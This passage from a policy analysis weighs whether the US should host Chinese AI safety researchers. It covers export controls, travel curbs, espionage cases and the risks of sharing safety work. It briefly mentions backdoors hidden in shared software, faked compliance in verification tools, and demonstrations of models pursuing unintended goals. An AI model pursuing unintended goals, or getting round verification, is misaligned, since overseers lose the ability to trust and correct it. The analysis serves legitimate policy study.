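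Companies may also need a deemed export licence before a Chinese employee can work with controlled technology. Nearly half of the licences approved between 2015 and 2019 were for Chinese nationals. In 2020 the Commerce Department ended an exemption for civilian employees, and waits for a decision grew from a few weeks to between six and eight months. University research remained mostly exempt because of the 1985 directive on fundamental research. That exemption is less useful in AI than it was in most Cold War sciences, because companies do much of the leading work and do not publish all of it.

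Congress has barred Chinese citizens from working at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia without a waiver, and several Republican senators want to extend the rule to all 17 national laboratories.

The United States and China first signed a science and technology agreement in 1979. It lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research, adds rules on sharing data, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It does not prohibit researchers in the two countries from writing papers together. According to a count by the company alphaXiv, cited in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), American and Chinese researchers had collaborated on AI research more often since 2018 than researchers from any other two countries. But an official exchange of AI safety researchers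 would require a new agreement.

### Chinese limits

During the Cold War, Americans worried about what Soviet visitors would take home, whereas China's government now seems to worry about what its own researchers will take abroad. The government's written rules are public, but most accounts of how officials treat AI researchers rely on anonymous sources.

The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* summarises a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that cited unnamed sources. There was no formal ban, but the sources said officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to visit the United States and its allies only for urgent reasons. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or emigrate, or that the United States would detain them as bargaining chips.

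In May 2026 Bloomberg, again citing anonymous sources, reported stricter controls under which some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify this report (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). The news site The Information separately reported that DeepSeek had asked some staff to surrender their passports (cited in Prior, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, 2026).

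Bloomberg's sources said in September that some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). It was unclear how many families this affected, and the measures were not a blanket ban. In the best-known case, China blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus and, according to Prior, barred its two founders from leaving.

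The public rules are narrower. The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, which took effect on 15 September 2026, lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (translation in Sinocism, 2026). The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans, and officials need not explain a ban to the person if doing so could affect national security. But the lawyers Song and Guan (2026) conclude that it creates no new system of exit approvals and does not allow officials to stop people from leaving just because of their occupation or employer. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the approvals must have some other basis, such as unpublished instructions or company rules.

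In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft covers transferring or licensing the technology and deploying it on foreign servers, but does not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. AsiaOne reported that the draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

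The draft does not appear to restrict travel directly, but it could affect travellers. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access or a laptop could count as exporting controlled technology. A researcher who explained an unpublished training method to colleagues in California might then break the export rules, and the September regulation would allow a ministry to stop him from leaving China next time. This would resemble the American "deemed export", except that China could punish its own citizen instead of refusing a foreigner. The draft's reach will depend on the final list and on how officials treat conversation.

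These limits are a problem for safety work because the people who know most about how DeepSeek or Alibaba trains and tests its models are probably the ones who find it hardest to travel. Staff at independent organisations can apparently still visit. An analyst at a Singapore research institute, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), thought that elite researchers would still find ways to move but that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". If so, each side will learn less from the other about both careful practice and capabilities.

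### AI trade-secret cases

The most serious proven AI case involved a company employee, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied to a personal account more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another.

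A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors later expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. For the espionage counts, they had to prove he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that the government received anything. One piece of evidence was his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure to match the international level.

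Two earlier cases came from Apple's self-driving car project, which also used AI. Xiaolang Zhang, who left to join a Chinese carmaker, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him in 2024 to 120 days in prison. Prosecutors charged Weibao Wang in 2023 with six counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He had flown to China in 2018, soon after agents searched his home, so no court has tried him.

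All three men worked for companies and took, or allegedly took, engineering documents. This fits the Soviet records, in which factory documents were usually worth more than anything from a university. It also suggests that better security inside companies would prevent more of these losses than limits on students. But prosecutors need evidence, and copying files usually leaves more of it than remembering what they contain. A researcher who goes home and uses his general skills has usually broken no law.

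Hackers can also steal secrets without anyone crossing a border. The Star mentions a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messaging system in early 2023. It cites the theft as evidence that fears about Chinese employees "are not unfounded". The theft is poor support for that claim because the hacker broke in from outside, and OpenAI's executives reportedly believed that he had no ties to a foreign government.

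### The China Initiative and its effects

The Justice Department had tried a broader approach with the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. The programme was supposed to find economic spies, but many of its cases against academics were for failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee.

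Several studies have tried to measure the effect on science:

- Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021-22. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. The team also used publication records to track departures. A Stanford summary of that research reports that departures rose by 75% after 2018, with about two-thirds of those who left going to China.
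- Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used CVs and publications to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6%.
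- Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with other foreigners.
- Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, looked at researchers in China. Those who had worked with Americans before the Initiative afterwards published work of lower average quality, with less accomplished co-authors, than would otherwise have been expected.

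The last result is the best evidence that the crackdown did China some harm, which supporters of the crackdown would count in its favour. The other three suggest that it also damaged American science. None of these results completely isolates the Initiative's effect. The rise in departures comes from a before-and-after comparison that includes the pandemic and a period of heavy Chinese recruitment. Flynn and colleagues' data begin two years before the Initiative, so they measure a general worsening of relations. The health investigations were a separate programme and mostly concerned medicine and biology.

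The studies may also overstate the effect on established AI researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers lived through most of the Initiative, and 87 of them stayed in the United States. High pay and access to the best computers may have outweighed their fears. The fall in new students applies better to AI, since Carnegie found that many more Chinese graduates now stay in China, though better jobs there would have kept some of them in any case.

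### Contact on AI safety

Most contact on AI safety happens at short meetings, which are more like Pugwash than the academic exchanges. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for senior scientists that began in Britain in October 2023 and continued in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

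These meetings have shown that prominent scientists from both countries can agree on what would be dangerous. This agreement is less significant than it may seem, because the participants were already worried about AI and their statements don't commit governments or companies to anything. As with Pugwash, it is harder to tell whether leaders listen to the scientists.

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended a private AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on a report by Politico. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the Americans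 particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down advanced AI if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

Short visits can help answer those questions about intentions. But Concordia does not build frontier models or speak for the Chinese government. Its staff may understand Chinese companies well and still not know what DeepSeek would do if the US government proposed a pause. Similarly, the doctors who described the Sverdlovsk outbreak to the Americans were apparently sincere but could not tell them what the military had done. Concordia's account is most useful where American researchers can check it against Chinese papers, company policies and the behaviour of released models.

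Official talks have been less regular. The governments met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia's newsletter aisafetychina, reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. After another summit in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

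Chinese scholars had suggested something similar in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for ways to communicate about AI incidents, technical exchanges on safety testing, and joint exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted a mechanism for reporting incidents. Their proposals may have helped, but the two governments have long had hotlines for other dangers, so a crisis channel for AI is an obvious idea.

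Cai also insisted on reciprocity. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments designed by the United States, and warned against using AI security to justify restricting scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. The Soviet dispute was about equal access to laboratories and archives, but a dispute over AI may be more about who writes the safety tests, which would be harder to settle with a quota.

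None of these contacts was designed to place Chinese safety researchers in American laboratories for months, as the interacademy exchange did for other sciences. A Chinese scientist can still work on AI safety in the United States for a year or more as a student, university visitor or employee. Some training programmes, such as MATS in Berkeley, also take people from abroad for a few months. But these places are open to individuals from many countries, and there are no matching places for Americans in China. No one expects the participants to take safety methods home, as the Chinese specialists in nuclear safeguards did.

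Some evidence suggests that contact has changed government policy. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter, the Geneva talks produced this agreement. Experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution had also been discussing military AI unofficially since 2019, so both governments had time to hear the idea. However, neither government had an obvious reason to let AI control its nuclear weapons, so the agreement may have recorded what they already intended. It also gives neither side a way to check the other's systems.

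For laboratories, the closest example is a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025. Like American companies' safety policies, it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the laboratory has used it to test models. The idea clearly spread from one country to the other, but it may have done so mainly through published documents, since the Shanghai researchers could read the American policies without meeting anyone. Concordia's foreign contacts may have helped it judge which parts were worth adopting, but there is no public evidence that a particular meeting or visit changed how a Chinese or American company trains or releases its models.

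## How AI safety research differs from what was shared in the Cold War

American and Soviet scientists mostly shared ideas, basic research and measurements, and the Soviet Union needed factories to make weapons from what its visitors learned. AI differs in who holds the knowledge, how far apart the rivals are, where the researchers end up living and how easily one side can use what the other has made. Some of these differences make hosting a rival's researchers safer than it was in the Cold War, and others make it more dangerous.

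### Companies, close rivals and migrants

Private companies hold most of the knowledge about building the strongest AI systems. A Soviet visitor to an American university was far from the factories where the most valuable know-how was. At an AI company, the same people do the research and build the product, so a visitor would be close to both. Hosting the visitor at a university is less risky because university researchers seldom have enough computing power to train a frontier model. The choice of host therefore matters more than it did for Soviet visitors.

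Governments also cannot arrange such visits by themselves. The Soviet state owned its institutes, whereas Washington would have to persuade a company to take a Chinese guest. Companies sometimes work with a rival country's researchers for their own reasons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which advanced the field worldwide by making it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory's first director later founded 01.AI, a Chinese AI company.

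The United States and China are much closer in ability than the Cold War rivals were. The Allen panel put the Soviet lag at 5 to 10 years in most technologies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so the real American lead could be larger. The gap may be smaller in hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that two leading open models, both Chinese, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap could widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) estimated in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months.

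With Chinese developers eight months behind, even a very large leak would save them only months, whereas Soviet officials claimed that some stolen documents saved years. RAND argues that a lead of a few months could still be important, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up. Americans also have more to gain from cooperation when Chinese researchers have similar ability, since the most successful joint projects with the Soviets brought together people of roughly equal expertise.

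Soviet visitors were supposed to go home, but most Chinese AI researchers with American jobs stay. This benefits American employers and reduces the leakage of knowledge to China, but it also limits the spread of safety practice, because a researcher who stays in California does not train colleagues in Shanghai. A programme meant to spread safety norms would need its participants to return, which would create much the same risk of leakage as the Soviet exchanges did.

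### Publication and copying

AI researchers publish a great deal, and Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way in July 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model from any country.

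Publishing a model's weights reduces what a visit can leak, because nobody needs to travel to see a model they can download. It also lets a government test a rival's models at home. American and British officials jointly tested the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models. But weights reveal little about how the developers chose the data, which experiments failed or what they did about dangerous test results. A visitor could still learn these things from colleagues.

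Stolen AI software is also easier to use than a stolen microchip, because anyone with a model's weights and enough suitable computers can run the model almost immediately. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, note that people can copy a model endlessly at no cost. One theft could erase the leader's advantage in a day, so the modest average losses to Soviet visitors are a poor guide to the worst case. However, a host can protect files more easily than conversation, because nobody can memorise a large model's weights and a visitor without access to the files cannot copy them.

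Chinese developers can also extract capabilities without meeting American researchers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this was the only explanation for China's progress.

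In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer's *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026) listed the ways American work adds to Chinese capabilities, including espionage, returning researchers, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and distillation. They thought distillation deserved particular attention because it probably has a large effect and is relatively easy to fix. If they and the committee are right, stricter visa rules would not stop one of the largest leaks.

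### Why safety methods can add capability

Many AI safety methods also make a model more useful, whereas a permissive action link did not make a bomb more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that get better ratings. Developers use this to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. RAND adds that a developer could use the same technique to make a model follow Communist Party ideology.

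Safety tests can also help a developer make a model more capable. A test of whether a model can assist with cyberattacks gives its developer a score to improve and may supply tasks to train on. Evaluators also need to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to get its best performance, which they call elicitation. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers later built this instruction into their reasoning models.

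The risk is harder to predict in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to RAND, interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. These designs did not make models safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, as Chinese companies are because of American export controls.

Safety methods can cause problems even when they work as intended. RAND worries that if AI were more controllable, China would be more willing to use it in its armed forces while it was still unreliable enough to start a crisis. That is possible, but the same objection would apply to almost any safety improvement, including those the United States makes for itself.

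### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford and RAND as well as Yoshua Bengio, assessed four areas of technical safety work. For each one they asked whether cooperation might:

- advance AI capabilities everywhere;
- help the rival catch up with the leader;
- expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

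| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

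Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for company safety policies. They got the lowest ratings because they mostly contain common knowledge, though countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Confirming a claim adds little to anyone's capabilities, and the partners can decide beforehand what to reveal. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited surveillance flights to certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre learn about its hardware and security, and that a partner builds a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

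Evaluations involve elicitation techniques and, in some fields, expert knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Partners can avoid most of this by testing for false or biased content instead. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing cluster, did worst because a partner could use it for almost anything, though the others might notice.

These ratings are preliminary expert judgements, not counts of past leaks, and they leave out the benefits. They apply to topics rather than individual visits. A harmless title does little to guarantee that the work is harmless, as Americans found when the Soviet metals project reappeared as work on corrosion.

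Protocols are safe to discuss partly because little new knowledge changes hands, and officials can negotiate them at short meetings, so low risk alone is not a reason to host researchers. Verification is a better reason for long joint work, because each government is more likely to trust a tool that its own specialists helped to build. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. The computing power used in training is a single quantity to measure, like a nuclear explosion's yield. But methods for measuring it are at an early stage, and a training run produces no signal that a station in another country can record.

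Other writers weigh the areas differently. RAND thought in January 2025 that it might be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether, which would exclude most work on verification. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, wants joint discussion of evaluations and safety testing. Bucknall and colleagues consider these harder to share but do not reject such work. The risk depends heavily on whether a test concerns bias or biological weapons.

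*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions demonstrations of misalignment, in which researchers show a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Such demonstrations could convince a rival that a danger is real while revealing little about how to build a stronger model. The paper raises them only as one possible way to reduce racing between countries.

### Six months at an American host

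Suppose a Chinese researcher comes to the United States for six months to work on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. The table shows what would probably happen at each host.

| Host | What the visitor would probably see | Limits the host could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| University | Open-weight models, company models available to the public, draft papers, colleagues' elicitation techniques | A choice of project, a logged computing allowance, exclusion from particular contracts |
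| Government institute | Test plans, methods of organising tests, perhaps unreleased models and secret knowledge about weapons or hacking | Separate rooms and networks, work on public models only, no access to secret material |
| Frontier laboratory | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, internal tools, discussion of training methods | No access to weights, questions to the model only through a monitored system, a separate network |

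The university has the least to lose, because the visitor could study Kimi K3 as easily in Beijing as in California, and colleagues would expect to publish most of what they showed him. He might still learn elicitation techniques some months early. The university could keep him off a project that used dangerous biological knowledge, but it would probably refuse to watch him all day, as Stanford refused to police Umnov. The 1985 directive would also limit what the government could demand.

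A government institute could enforce the strictest limits on a Chinese visitor because it already has to protect secrets. It would need those limits because the American and British institutes have tested at least one OpenAI model before its release, and companies might stop sharing unreleased models if a Chinese visitor worked nearby. The institute could give the visitor a separate project on public models, such as how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions in training. The visitor would also learn how the institute plans and reviews its tests. RAND considers this a relatively safe subject, and it might be the most useful thing to take back to a Chinese laboratory.

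Visiting researchers could learn the most about careful practice at frontier laboratories. Staff there decide what to do when a model they hope to sell fails a safety test, and little about those decisions is published. But a visitor who helped with the tests would also learn what the next model can do and perhaps how the company trained it.

Technical limits could prevent the worst loss, the theft of the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues report early evidence that secure testing systems can keep test data private, and a company would need similar protection for its model. Conversation is harder to control. Informal contact would be the reason to spend six months in the building, but the company could not supervise it. If the company forbade the visitor to discuss anything unpublished, he could do much the same work from China through a remote connection.

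The company might also need a deemed export licence for this placement, and a visitor from a Chinese company might need his own government's approval to travel.

### Proposals and objections

RAND proposed that the United States engage with Chinese experts without spreading technology. The two sides would discuss how to manage risks, which AI capabilities should count as "red lines", how to report incidents and how to run a safety institute. Americans might learn about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND also saw these meetings as a way to build relationships in case the two countries later needed to cooperate more closely.

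The proposal carries little risk, and experts could begin with short meetings. But it would pass on little of the practical skill people learn by working together. If American companies ever needed to share a complex safety method quickly, contacts made in meetings about incident reports might not be enough.

Goldstein and Salib want the two governments to share AI itself. They argue that a race for military dominance could tempt the country that is behind to attack before it loses, and that neither will give up AI because its civilian benefits are too large. Sharing would cost almost nothing because models are easy to copy, but each country would suspect the other of keeping its best model secret. So they propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one and giving the merged laboratory enough money and computing power to stay ahead of everyone else. Each country would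 get its own version of the models and roughly half the computing power for running them. Ideas would spread among the laboratory's staff, and they see such leaks as an advantage.

The proposal for a joint laboratory reverses the usual objection to exchanges, and whether it makes sense depends on whether two equally powerful rivals would be safer than one with a lead. Even if they would, the proposal does not fully solve the problem of trust, because either government could use what its researchers learned in the laboratory to build a better model in secret, much as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat. Copying a model would also not by itself make the countries equal, since computing power would have to be divided equally too.

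In Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, from November 2026, experts disagreed about whether the United States should be more open or more closed to China in science. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* takes the more open side, arguing that China is now a leader in science, so broad cuts to collaboration would stop Americans from seeing what it is doing. It reports that joint publications have fallen by about 20% in recent years.

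In remarks summarised by the National Academies, Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, rejects the idea that the United States needs China to deal with problems such as climate change and weapons proliferation. She favours continued dialogue but wants scientific collaboration to rest on transparency and reciprocity. Both would be hard to achieve in AI, because American companies would be reluctant to open their laboratories and China restricts travel by some of the people Americans would most like to meet.

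In May 2026, some members of Congress introduced a stricter bill, the SIRA Act, which would ban federal research funding for work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. The ban would cover joint papers, shared data, staff exchanges and student supervision, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article opposing the bill in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. It would be simple to apply, but it would treat work on incident reporting the same as work on cyberattacks.

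In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) instead propose that scientists sort joint projects by security risk and rule out the most dangerous. This is closer to the approach of Bucknall and colleagues. Scientists understand the research better than the people who write blacklists, but they also have an interest in approving their own collaborations.

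Chinese experts mostly warn against treating too much as a security threat. According to aisafetychina, Xiao Qian calls a sweeping agreement with the United States "unrealistic" and favours narrow cooperation where both countries clearly face the same risk. In her own article, Xiao argues that viewing every AI advance as one country's gain and the other's loss makes safety cooperation politically difficult when it is most needed. She also fears that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Chen (2026) reports in *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* that researchers at Fudan University want continuous dialogue and clear boundaries between security and development.

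Xiao criticizes Washington, but the reported travel controls suggest that China's government has also begun to treat AI researchers as a security matter.
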